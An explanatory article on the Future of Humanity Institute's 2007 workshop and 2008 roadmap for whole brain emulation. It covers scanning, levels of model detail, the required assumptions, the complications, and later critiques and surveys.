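# The Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap of the Future of Humanity Institute, 2007 to 2013

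## The 2007 workshop and the report that came out of it

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is a proposed technology for running a particular brain as software. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a model from the scan, and run the model on a computer, where it should behave essentially as the original brain would. Science fiction readers know the idea as "uploading". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and whether anyone can is an open question. Most later work on that question starts from a technical report by Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist by training, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher. Both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, which held a two-day workshop on the subject in May 2007. Their report, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008), set out what such a project would require, and they called it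 a roadmap.

Brains process information largely through neurons, or nerve cells. A neuron receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends signals along another fibre, the axon. Neurons signal to each other at junctions called synapses, where a signal may excite or inhibit the receiving cell, strongly or weakly. Sandberg and Bostrom give figures of about a hundred billion neurons and 10^15 connections for a human brain. Most neuroscientists think that learning changes the pattern and strength of these connections, so a scan that didn't capture them would miss much of what makes one brain different from another.

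Sandberg and Bostrom write that emulating a brain requires the ability to scan it, interpret the scan and simulate the result. The scanning method they thought most likely would destroy the brain. Technicians would remove it, fix the tissue chemically, cut it into thin slices and image the slices with electron microscopes, which can show single synapses. To interpret the scan, software would align the images, trace every fibre from slice to slice, find the synapses, sort the cells into types and estimate the quantities a model needs, such as the strength of each synapse. The simulation would run equations for all of those cells together, on a computer with enough memory and speed. It would also include some kind of simulated body and surroundings, because people deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within days, and an emulated person might too.

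### Earlier proposals

Sandberg and Bostrom regard *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, a 1989 Xerox technical report by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, as the first careful analysis of the problem. Merkle predicted that a complete map of the human brain's cellular connections was "only a few decades away", and supported the prediction with a budget. Because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 100 nanometres across, he called for a resolution of 10 nanometres. At that resolution, a brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres contains about 1.3 × 10^21 voxels (three-dimensional pixels). A clean reading takes some 48,000 electrons per voxel, or roughly ten million coulombs for the whole brain, which over three years is a steady current of a tenth of an ampere. A thousand electron microscopes could supply this at 0.1 milliamperes each, about the most that instruments of the day delivered.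 At half a million dollars apiece, they would use half of a one-billion-dollar budget.

This calculation is serious, but it covers only the cost of taking pictures. Merkle admitted to treating function "all too briefly", hoped that chemical stains would eventually reveal it, and noted that nobody had yet traced neural tissue without a human checking the work.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had described a stranger route in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon, whose hand branches into billions of tiny fingers, exposes the outer layer of a conscious patient's brain. According to the web summary *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, sensors on the fingertips monitor the exposed cells until a computer can reproduce their activity. The surgeon then removes those cells, connects the tissue beneath to the simulation, and repeats the process layer by layer until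 the skull is empty. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec presented such operations as real and desirable prospects, since superintelligent machines would otherwise leave people behind.

Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that anyone would first emulate a brain by gradual replacement, because the equipment would have to scan a living, changing brain while taking over the functions of the parts already removed. They granted that a gradual transfer might calm fears of losing one's consciousness, but they also cited the philosopher John Searle, who argued that consciousness would fade away during the replacement.

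In 1994 the economist Robin Hanson was the first to consider how minds that could be copied would affect an economy. In 1995 Eugene Leitl proposed freezing a brain, dividing it into blocks less than a millimetre wide, and thawing them one at a time for staining. He gave less detail on how to scan the blocks or run a model of the brain.

### Two days in Oxford

Merkle, Hanson and Leitl took part in the workshop of 26 and 27 May 2007. The institute had invited people from computational neuroscience (the mathematical modelling of nerve cells and circuits), brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology, and had circulated a whitepaper for them to add to. Hanson counted about a dozen attendees, most of them scientists who scan and model brains. Sandberg and Bostrom list thirteen names, and their list is rather more mixed. John Fiala and Kenneth Hayworth worked on reconstructing brain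 tissue from electron microscope images, and Randal Koene wrote software that models how neurons grow. But the list also includes three philosophers (Toby Ord, Rebecca Roache and Nick Shackel), the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas, and Hanson. The organisers' informal poll on how much detail an emulation needs therefore had few voters, all picked by the organisers, and some were not brain scientists.

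Sandberg and Bostrom kept economics, ethics, theory of mind and personal identity off the programme. They thought such discussions would go better once people understood the brain more fully, and that later workshops could take them up. That is a fair reason for narrowing a two-day meeting, but it is a little inconsistent with the opening of their report, which justifies studying emulation partly by the economic impact of copyable brains and the prospect of backup copies of people. By 2023 Sandberg was urging colleagues to consider ethics and security early in development, according to *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the record of a follow-up meeting held by Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes ambitious technologies.

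Hanson described the mood in a blog post, *Scientists as Parrots*, written as the 2007 workshop ended. The scientists were professional, alert to complications, and mostly optimistic about scanning, modelling and eventually emulating whole brains, including human ones. When someone asked whether they would be interested in a consensus statement on feasibility and likely rates of progress, they began to worry about their funding. Their research is expensive, and they usually describe it to funding agencies in other terms. They expected the agencies to react badly to anything framed as "whole brain emulation".

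Hanson took this as an example of scientists' general habit of telling funders and the public what they think the funders want to hear. As a remedy, he wished for a prediction market, where people bet on how things will turn out. He argued that if the agencies had good reasons for their negativity, they should be willing to bet. A commenter on the post objected that betting may expose a mistaken belief about what is feasible, but a funder may simply think that the research would not benefit humanity, which no market will settle.

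One of the organisers also replied, probably Bostrom, since another commenter vouches for "Nick's summary". The organiser said that the scientists already had trouble getting funding, whatever they called their work. Some thought that explaining the larger goal would help them, others feared that it would hurt, and a few hoped that the institute might help to build a community behind the research. The organiser added that the workshop was meant to assess the state of the art and the remaining difficulties, not to promote the field.

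The two accounts are compatible, but the reply softens some of the criticism in Hanson's title, since scientists who cannot agree on how to describe a distant goal are not quite parroting their funders. The effect on outsiders is much the same, though, because the scientists never signed a forecast that reflected the optimism Hanson saw in the room.

It is not entirely clear whose views the report contains. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, describes it as a compilation of articles by the participants, edited by Sandberg and Bostrom. Sandberg and Bostrom say they combined the whitepaper with additions the participants suggested, and only their own names are on the cover. It is safer to attribute the estimates in the report to the two of them.

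### The 2008 report

The report runs to about 130 pages, and Sandberg and Bostrom call it a first draft. Its main chapters cover scanning, image interpretation, neural simulation and computing, in that order, with shorter ones on the simulated body, its environment and ways of checking the results. To make their forecasts, Sandberg and Bostrom take a series of levels of detail, from crude functional modules down to molecules, and estimate how many things a model would have to track at each level. They convert that number into storage and computing power, then extend past trends in hardware prices to find when a large enough machine would become affordable. The resulting date is the earliest at which computing would permit an emulation at that level, and does not predict that the scanning or the neuroscience will be ready by then.

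They also asked who would pay for each technology. Computer makers would keep improving hardware for their own markets, while microscopy and neural modelling depended mainly on research budgets. Some tasks, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks or inferring a neuron's function from an image, had hardly any backers. Sandberg and Bostrom singled these out as the areas most in need of support and the hardest to forecast, which gives more weight to the worries about money at the workshop.

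Sandberg and Bostrom consider the objection that it was too early to write a roadmap. They reply that the economic and social consequences of emulation could be immense, so even a low probability deserves investigation, and that weak methods are better than ignoring the question. Without studying it, they argue, no one could form a grounded view of how near or how feasible emulation is. On its own, this argument would justify a roadmap for any sufficiently dramatic technology, and weak methods can make guesses look more precise than they are. Sandberg and Bostrom were aware of this danger and borrowed a standard to guard against it.

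The standard came from *Falsifiable design* (2007), a blog post that the computer scientist Nick Szabo had published three months before the workshop. Szabo started from patent law, which requires an inventor to describe an invention well enough for another engineer to build it without a research project. Nobody can describe a far-off technology that fully, so Szabo proposed a more relaxed rule. The description need only be good enough to set up a series of experiments that would lead to a working invention if they succeeded and would show that the design probably cannot work if they failed. Designers must therefore name the assumptions that no laboratory has tested and propose experiments to test them. Szabo regarded designs that nobody can test as just entertaining science fiction, and accepted consistency with known physics as enough only in very predictable fields, such as computer science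 or the calculation of orbits.

Emulation falls on both sides of that line. Running a very large model depends mostly on software and hardware, which are fairly predictable. Whether an image of a synapse shows how that synapse behaves is a biological question, and Szabo's rule requires much more in biology.

Sandberg and Bostrom list their assumptions and propose definite experiments for some of the uncertainties. To learn whether electron microscope images reveal function, they would scan a piece of nervous system whose workings are already known and see whether various methods of interpretation can recover those workings from the images. They also say the whole project would fail if no level of detail between the atom and the whole brain were enough to predict what happens at larger scales. Their proposed test of this is much looser. They expect the answer to come mainly from computational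 neuroscience and from trial and error with small emulations, but anyone whose emulation failed at one level could always say that the next level down would work. The report therefore only partly meets Szabo's standard on its most important assumption.

Sandberg and Bostrom also thought emulation a better-defined goal than artificial intelligence because progress toward it could be measured. They wrote that AI researchers had no clear metric of how far they were from success. Merkle had made the same complaint in 1989, quoting the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who thought that the process might take 500 years or be just around the corner. The target of emulation already exists, so researchers can count its parts, state the resolution that a microscope must reach, and compare both numbers with what present equipment can do. On their hypothesis, emulation also doesn't require a theory of intelligence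 first. A complete record of the parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment would be enough, much as a programmer can run an old game on an emulator without knowing how the game works.

This argument has some merit, but the metric is only as good as the choice of level, and the computing demands of the levels differ by many orders of magnitude. Researchers can know exactly what their goal is without knowing how far away it is. Foresight Institute called its 2023 meeting partly because progress in AI, the field supposedly without a metric, had led people to ask whether anyone could speed up emulation enough to keep pace.

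Later reviewers have used the 2008 report as their baseline. Carboncopies' *Oxford Roadmap Review* opened with an online workshop on 1 June 2019, where some of the 2007 participants began a corrected edition. Foresight Institute gathered about thirty researchers in Oxfordshire on 22 and 23 May 2023, including Hanson, Hayworth, Koene and Todd Huffman from the original group, because nobody had evaluated the field comprehensively since the roadmap. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) kept the roadmap's distinction between a simulation, which need only match a system's outputs, and an emulation, which must also reproduce what causes those outputs inside the system. They revised the list of capabilities to put recording activity in living brains alongside mapping the structure of dead ones.

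## What counts as an emulation and how much detail it needs

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where a program can imitate another machine by reproducing its low-level operations. Sandberg and Bostrom use it for a model that has all the relevant properties of the original system, including the inner causes of its behaviour, whereas a simulation has only some of them.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Max Schons, who led their project, told the Allen Institute in May 2026 that language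 models are brain simulators in a sense, since they replicate some human behaviour with a different architecture.

A footnote in the 2008 report makes the distinction more exact. Take a system S whose state at time t is x(t). At each step a rule f combines that state with the inputs I to give the next state, and a rule g turns the state into an output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, T, has its own state X(t) and rules F and G. T simulates S if it starts from nearly the same state, X(0) = x(0) + ε2, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within a tolerance. The printed formula applies the tolerance to the states, |x(t) − X(t)| < ε1, which is stricter than the surrounding text. T emulates S if it simulates S and F = f, allowing for a one-to-one translation between the two sets of states. Requiring F = f excludes a model whose outputs match only because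 somebody chose a convenient G.

Chaos is a problem for this definition because, in a chaotic system, tiny differences between two starting states grow until the histories that follow have little in common. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. No scan will capture a brain's state perfectly, so ε2 is never zero, and a model of a chaotic brain would eventually exceed any error tolerance. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that brains are probably not simulable in this strict sense, but argue that brains are also noisy and still have meaningful states. On their looser standard, an emulation need only keep its errors smaller than the brain's own noise, so that its history is one the original might have had.

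That seems the right standard, since nobody becomes a different person because a few synapses misfire. But it makes success harder to check, because researchers could no longer compare the model with the original brain spike by spike. They would need to know the range of ways the original might have behaved, and the scan would have destroyed it. Errors smaller than the noise are also harmless only if they are equally random. If a model made every synapse of one type slightly too strong, the emulated brain could drift into a state that the original would never enter.

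The formulas also leave open which variables belong in x. Someone who emulates an old computer copies the bits in its memory and the way the processor handles them, and ignores the electronics underneath. Sandberg and Bostrom add that the right level can vary within one machine, because an emulator may take shortcuts with arithmetic but need a detailed model of the circuits to reproduce an analogue video effect. Most of the problem in emulating a brain is deciding what counts as "relevant", which engineers already know for a computer.

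### Degrees of success

Sandberg and Bostrom list nine criteria of success, numbered from 1a to 6c. A "parts list" (1a) is an inventory of all the objects at some size scale, with their properties and interactions. A "complete scan" (1b) is a high-resolution, three-dimensional image of a whole brain. A "brain database" (2) combines the two, so that every object in the scanned brain has its own entry. These three do not run, so they are not properly emulations, though each would be useful to neuroscientists.

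The next three levels run. A functional emulation (3) produces a broad range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness. A species-generic emulation (4) has the full range of typical behaviour and can learn as well as a normal member of the species. An individual emulation (5) has activity characteristic of one particular brain and keeps most of its memories and skills. People who knew an emulated animal should be able to recognise it.

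The last three criteria concern persons. An emulation meets criterion 6a if it can fill a social role, for example by doing all the tasks of a human job or, in the most demanding case, by passing for the original person among people who knew them. It meets 6b if it has conscious experiences of the same kind as the original brain would have had. It meets 6c if it continues the original person, so that someone about to be scanned could rationally care about the emulation's future as their own.

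Sandberg and Bostrom pursue criteria 1 to 5 and set the sixth group aside, citing the difficulties of consciousness. This is reasonable for 6b and 6c, but less clearly so for 6a, which they think requires no strong metaphysical assumptions and which an employer of emulated workers would care about. A rather poor copy of someone could also meet criterion 5, which requires only that the emulation's activity resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's does.

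A sufficiently detailed emulation would plausibly meet most of the criteria at once. A simulation of every particle in a brain should succeed even if consciousness depends on quantum effects, and a physical duplicate would meet every criterion except perhaps 6c. Neither is practical, so the useful question is how much detail a project can leave out.

### What has to be true

Sandberg and Bostrom consider physicalism, the view that everything depends on the physical, convenient but not essential, since some non-physicalist theories would also let an emulation have a mind. Conscious emulations (6b) require multiple realizability, meaning that different physical systems can have the same mental states. Sandberg and Bostrom also rely on six assumptions about computation and the brain.

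Computability is the assumption that a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, could compute whatever the brain does, or that any uncomputable remainder makes no difference to behaviour. A clear example of a mental ability that no Turing machine could have would refute it, and repeated, otherwise inexplicable failures of emulation would be weaker evidence against it. Simulation tractability is the separate assumption that a computer that could actually be built can run the model at the finest level of detail it needs. This assumption is false if that level turns out to be, say, individual molecules and no computer capable of simulating the brain at that level can be built.

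Component tractability requires scientists to understand the parts at that level well enough to model them accurately. This assumption would be false if some kind of synapse kept behaving in ways no model could predict. Non-organicism is the assumption that knowing the parts and their interactions is enough to emulate a brain, without a total understanding of it. A model with the right parts and interactions that still behaved unlike a brain would refute it.

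Brain-centredness is the assumption that only the brain and some parts of the body need simulating. Neurons in the spinal cord also learn, so an emulation attached to a generic cord might be practically paralysed for subjective months while it adapted. Scanning the cord as well would add very little work, since it has about 13.5 million neurons and weighs 2.5% as much as the brain. The assumption would be seriously threatened only if behaviour depended on fine detail throughout the body. Sandberg and Bostrom think a fairly simple model of body chemistry would do, with some 2,000 to 2,500 compounds whose levels mostly take about a second or longer to change. A model that had to include interactions between proteins would need to cover about 650,000 of them.

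They regard emulation as a way to test many of these assumptions, since major discrepancies should show up if, for example, the computability assumption is false. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, similarly thought that work on emulation could aid philosophical research. A successful emulation would be informative, but a failed one would be much less so, because a bad scan, a wrong model of a synapse and an uncomputable brain could all produce the same misbehavior.

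### Scale separation

The sixth assumption, scale separation, is the most important. It holds that a brain can be modelled correctly without including its smallest parts. Physicists often predict large systems while ignoring small ones, when the processes involved differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or speed and so become uncoupled. In brains, however, small disturbances can sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. Experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron.

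In Sandberg and Bostrom's example of a laser, atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, but an accurate simulation can leave the atoms out and track only how the modes of light grow and decay. Bits are likewise enough to emulate a computer because its logic is separate from its electric currents. A turbulent fluid lacks this separation, so predicting its large-scale flow requires simulating the small scales as well.

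If brains are like turbulence in this respect, emulation is infeasible. A model at any scale would omit smaller-scale influences that change what happens at that scale, so its internal causes would differ from the brain's. Scientists could still build useful models of particular phenomena, but not a working copy of the whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several places where a cut-off might lie. A simple model of how a synapse affects signals might replace its detailed chemistry, or equations for concentrations might replace individual molecules. They think it less likely that a model could use groups of neurons called minicolumns in place of individual neurons. The atomic scale is another likely cut-off, but simulating a brain at that scale would take a great deal of computing power.

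Emulation needs scale separation and simulation tractability to hold at the same level of detail, which is considerably more demanding than either alone. A cut-off at the atomic scale, for example, would technically satisfy the scale separation assumption but would be useless because the simulation would be intractable.

The 2008 report gives biological evidence both for and against the need for fine chemical detail in an emulation. Chemical processes inside neurons take anywhere from less than a millisecond to weeks, so there does not seem to be a clean gap between slow chemistry and fast electricity. The tiny protrusions on dendrites where many synapses sit hold so few molecules of some kinds that random fluctuations matter, so modeling them as smooth concentrations may fail there. On the other hand, many of the roughly 200 chemical species known to take part in changing synapses may be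 redundant ways of performing a few functions, and a model might need to reproduce only those functions. Sandberg and Bostrom also point out that modeling the statistics of the molecules may be enough.

In a paper published in December 2025, Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru denied that brains have this kind of separation. SciTechDaily's *The Brain's Strange Way of Computing Could Explain Consciousness* cites the paper, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises its argument. They hold that processes from ion channels (the pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane) up to brain-wide rhythms are so densely coupled that a change at one scale alters the entire computation. They do not restrict consciousness to living tissue, because other materials might be organised in the same way, but they hold that conventional digital computers are not.

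If this is right in its strong form, the roadmap's central assumption is false. But evidence that the scales influence one another isn't enough to establish the strong form. In a computer, a voltage change large enough to flip one bit may change the whole calculation, yet engineers can still ignore voltages because changes too small to flip a bit don't affect the result. For brains, the question is whether small-scale differences that leave the larger-scale variables unchanged go on to alter behaviour.

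### Eleven levels of detail

At the workshop, John Fiala proposed a scale of possible models, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted. Higher levels have finer detail, and from level 4 to level 10 each model includes what the previous one had.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and its processing at a high level, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Functional areas and the links between them that all members of a species share |
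| 3 | Analogue network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons, and their connections |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual firing and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages within each cell |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters in each part of a cell |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active |
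| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins have joined into larger units |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those units sit, and the cell's internal geometry |
| 10 | Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

A coarse model requires little data, but the data are very complex (at the extreme, the content of someone's mental processes), and a modeller would have to understand what whole brain areas compute. A fine model requires enormous amounts of simple data and relies on better understood physics, but the computing power needed rises steeply with the level of detail. At level 11, quantum limits on what any scan can measure may be the obstacle.

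An informal poll at the workshop seemed to show a consensus on levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that elements of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first, though most of a mature emulation could run at levels 4 or 5 once people understood the basics. For levels 4 to 6, participants settled on scanning at 5×5×50 nanometres, which is fine enough for the thinnest fibres. This resolution largely determines how long scanning takes. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to one brain, and that level 6 or finer was probably necessary to capture everything that ion channels, proteins and unreliable synapses contribute. Other participants set the minimum for individual properties at level 5.

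One difference between levels 4 and 5 is that level 4 allows a neuron to be modelled as a single point, while level 5 requires compartment models, which divide each cell into small electrical segments and compute the voltage in each. Branches of a dendrite can combine signals nonlinearly, so that parts of one neuron act like small networks, and Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that a point model could reproduce this. But they also report that a simple two-variable model, published by Izhikevich in 2003, can show 21 features of real neurons' firing, compared with 19 for the classic Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which represent the actual ion currents. Izhikevich's model also needs only about a hundredth of the arithmetic. A result like this could justify leaving out finer detail, but the comparison covered only the cell body, without dendrites or synapses.

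*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a much larger poll of 312 neuroscientists, some of them specialists in how brains store memories and the rest from a computational neuroscience conference. Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular details. That seems to favour the coarser end of the workshop's range, but a majority also thought that reading a memory from a static brain would require measuring at least some instances of the types and locations of individual biomolecules. The options ranged from quantum states up to structures of about 500 nanometres, and most respondents ruled out only features at the atomic scale or below.

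The survey also included a question closer to the roadmap's. Respondents estimated the chance that researchers could in theory build an emulation with an animal's long-term memories from a detailed structural map of its brain and recordings of brain activity from other members of its species. The median estimate was 40%, rising to 62% if the recordings came from the same animal. The response rates were low (12.1% of the memory specialists and 7.3% of the others), and many respondents must have been guessing, but they agreed less than the participants in the workshop poll. Their estimates of the chance that a well-preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories clustered around 10% and 75%.

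By 2025 the definition of emulation itself had shifted a little. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation if it implements the brain's internal causes "at a chosen level of biophysical detail", and treat its faithfulness as a separate quantity to measure. They set out minimum requirements for what they call a minimal brain emulation. According to the website for their work, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, such a model must:

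- include approximately all of the brain's neurons
- follow an accurate map of the connections between them, down to the synapse
- distinguish diverse types of cell
- represent each neuron by at least a point
- run at the timescale of neuronal spiking

This is roughly Fiala's level 4, the coarse end of the 2007 consensus. The website also requires a "whole brain" model to cover 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume, whereas an earlier version required 90% of the neurons.

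Anyone can check whether a model satisfies these rules. But under them, a model can count as an emulation and still behave nothing like the brain it came from. Sandberg and Bostrom would have called such a model a simulation, since some relevant property must be missing. Zanichelli and colleagues say that their minimum is necessary but not sufficient, and that only experiments will reveal which details matter. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a companion article, gives a stricter personal list that also includes some non-neuronal cells and hormone-like signalling, but acknowledges that no official list exists.

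Other researchers would grade the models differently. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) would use functional tests to help choose which details to give up. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes a scale based on the resolution and completeness of the biological measurements available to constrain a model, and on whether researchers can update them.

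### Complications

Brains may also process information in ways that a standard model of neurons and synapses leaves out. Sandberg and Bostrom considered thirteen candidates and informally estimated how likely an emulation is to need each one and how hard it would be to include.

| Complication | Needed? | Difficulty if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term synaptic adaptation | Very likely | Minor |
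| Unknown neurotransmitters and neuromodulators | Very likely | Minor |
| Unknown ion channels | Very likely | Minor |
| Spinal cord | Likely | Minor |
| Volume transmission | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Body chemistry | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| New neurons and remodelling | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Glia | Possible | Minor |
| Ephaptic (direct electrical) effects | Possible | Medium |
| Dynamical state | Very unlikely | Profound |
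| Quantum computation | Very unlikely | Profound |
| Analogue computation | Very unlikely | Profound |
| True randomness | Very unlikely | Medium to profound |

The table is suspiciously convenient. In it, everything that an emulation very likely needs is easy to add, and everything that would ruin the project is very unlikely. The brain may really be like this, but these are informal estimates by people drawing up a roadmap, so they deserve some scrutiny, and they are more convincing in some rows than in others.

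The table's row on neuromodulators is the weakest. These are chemical signals that alter how many neurons respond, often outside the wired connections. In 2008 researchers knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how many remained by counting receptors in the human genome not yet matched to a signal. There were 150 to 200 of these in 2003, and they estimated that at seven or eight matches a year, scientists would finish in about twenty years and find around fifty more transmitters. They rated the difficulty "minor" because a new modulator would resemble the known ones. That rating reflects the difficulty of adding an effect to a program, but not of discovering what the effect is. Elsewhere in the same chapter they call modelling all these interactions "probably crucial" and describe the quantitative models it requires as a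 sizeable challenge. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues found that brain models still largely omitted neuromodulation, and that sensors existed for only a small fraction of the signals.

Volume transmission is the spread of signals through the fluid between cells, which fills about a fifth of the brain. Nitric oxide (misnamed "nitrous oxide" in the 2008 text) can travel 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres from the cell that releases it, and neighbouring synapses can detect dopamine up to 20 micrometres away. A model would need the shape of the spaces between cells, which the scan should supply, and a simulation of diffusion. A coarse grid would be enough for fast, far-reaching gases, but larger molecules might need one nearly as fine as the neurons.

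Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, pass waves of calcium among themselves and excite or inhibit nearby neurons, though biologists long regarded them as mere support. If this processing proves important and fine-grained, an emulation would have to include glia much as it includes neurons, and would need at least ten times the storage. That seems more than a "minor" change, although computation would grow much less than memory because glial signals take seconds or more.

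The estimate for dynamical state has firmer support. A scan of dead tissue records structure but not ongoing activity, so most proposed scanning methods would be useless if a person's mind depended on that activity. But people have recovered from comas, and from cold-water near-drownings in which brain activity stopped for a time. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite similar evidence that patients keep their long-term memories after surgery in which deep cooling stops brain activity. An emulated person would probably lose only memories of the period just before the scan.

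Quantum computation in the brain would be a far bigger obstacle to emulation, but the evidence for it is poor. Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates that quantum states in the relevant parts of a neuron break down within 10^-20 to 10^-13 seconds, about ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons work. Supporters of quantum consciousness reply that something might protect these states, and some physicists have proposed that microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells, act as quantum computers. If each of the roughly 10^16 microtubules in the brain's neurons stored one quantum bit, an ordinary computer would need 2^(10^16) bits to emulate them. If quantum effects operated only within each cell, emulation would take 10^11 linked quantum computers of 130,000 quantum bits each. Sandberg and Bostrom object that if microtubules had such a capacity, a large brain made of neurons that use a lot of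 energy would seem unnecessary.

The worry about analogue computation is more common and easier to answer. A computer can represent the brain's continuous quantities in discrete steps as small as needed, and each additional bit of precision improves the signal-to-noise ratio by about six decibels. Precision beyond the brain's own noise gains nothing. Electrical recordings from brain tissue commonly fluctuate by millivolts over a background of tens of microvolts, a ratio of perhaps a hundred to one, which requires only about seven bits. Good pseudorandom numbers should also be enough to reproduce the brain's randomness, unless its noise contains hidden variables that matter, for which there is no evidence.

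### How much understanding the project needs

The case for emulation over other approaches to machine intelligence rests heavily on non-organicism. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation requires knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and how it responds to signals, but not why it is organised that way. Some neuroscientists, for example, suspect that synchronised oscillations bind the features of a perceived object together. If the oscillations arise from the properties of neurons, a correct model of the neurons will oscillate too, even if its makers don't know what the oscillations are for.

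That argument is convincing about running a finished model, but building one takes more understanding. The programmer of a games emulator needs the chip's instruction set, which its designers wrote down, whereas neuroscientists have to discover the equivalent by experiment. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", because researchers need theories to recognise which data are relevant, and need to know something about higher-level phenomena to tell whether a simulation is working. They also note that biologically detailed models tend to have many free parameters. Zanichelli and colleagues add that passively recording a brain's activity is often not enough to determine these parameters, so researchers must also disturb neurons and observe the effects. Most of the evidence on whether wiring alone could predict activity comes from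 the fruit fly.

Emulation also needs more computing power when researchers understand less, because they have to simulate every detail they don't know to be dispensable. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to need finer levels of detail than later ones for this reason. Non-organicism and simulation tractability are therefore in tension. In effect, emulation replaces a theory of the mind with a very large amount of cell biology. This may still be worthwhile, because cell biologists have established methods for studying neurons, while nobody has an established method for explaining intelligence.

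### Mandelbaum's objection

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts that an uploaded connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, would reproduce a person's character, intelligence and experience. He grants, for the sake of argument, that every mental event is a physical event. He also dismisses the objection that minds need bodies, because simulating a body and some objects to handle would be trivial compared with copying a brain. He questions which properties of the brain are relevant, and thinks the answer depends on one's theory of consciousness.

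Mandelbaum considers three theories of consciousness. Two of them define consciousness by what mental states do, so an emulation might be conscious. According to the higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when another mental state is about it. According to the global workspace theory, a state is conscious when many other processes, such as reasoning and speech, can use it. According to the third, the biological theory, consciousness depends on the specific neural hardware. The philosopher Ned Block defends this theory and appeals to experiments in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. If a cue then picks out a row, they can report three or four of its letters, whichever row it is, but without a cue they can report only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that people consciously see more than they can report, which is hard to explain if being conscious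 just means being available for report. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is still a live option, not that it is true.

His second argument does not depend on Block. A connectome leaves out neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine, which can silence a whole circuit or switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, every neuron and synapse is subject to them. Drugs change people's moods without changing their wiring, and testosterone levels predict aggression. So defenders of emulation must either accept the biological theory or become what he calls subneural functionalists, who hold that the mind depends on the function of things smaller than neurons. He thinks the second option removes most of the appeal of emulation, because the smaller the parts, the more there is to know and to upload, and at the level of individual molecules the project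 would be hopeless.

Much of Mandelbaum's argument is correct, but it hardly affects the roadmap, which already adopts the position he describes as destructive. Its levels 5 and 6 include ion channels and neurotransmitter concentrations, and its complications table rates even undiscovered neuromodulators as very likely necessary. Mandelbaum thinks subneural functionalism violates non-organicism, but that assumption is only that one need not understand the whole, and it allows parts of any size. He also moves quickly from neuromodulators to molecule-for-molecule copying, skipping the levels in between, where a handful of concentrations might be enough. Hanson, in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, replies that in every discussion of emulation he has seen in over three decades, people accepted that more detail means more work, and nearly everyone expected wiring alone to be insufficient.

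Mandelbaum also argues that an unconscious emulation would be useless even as a worker. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a mind without feelings might have no motivation. It might also have no beliefs, if beliefs must interact with desires to count as beliefs. Uploads would then be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to control. Hanson answers that an emulation by definition has the same inputs and outputs as the original brain. Employers could select, train and monitor it as they would the person, and they have never needed to know whether their staff's motivations are real.

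A commenter on Hanson's post, a former student of Mandelbaum's, objects that Hanson is attacking a straw man. The commenter is right that Mandelbaum is discussing a copy of the connectome alone, which would behave differently from the original. Mandelbaum asks whether such a copy would still be you if it were a sickly sloth and you were full of energy and ideas. The commenter still thinks Mandelbaum's argument probably fails.

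The two sides are mostly talking about different machines. A copy of the wiring alone would probably behave wrongly, as Hanson agrees, and criterion 5 would already count the sloth as a failure. A model that did reproduce the effects of neuromodulators on behaviour would get up and work whenever the original would have, even if it had no real feelings. But Hanson cannot establish by definition that anyone can build such a model.

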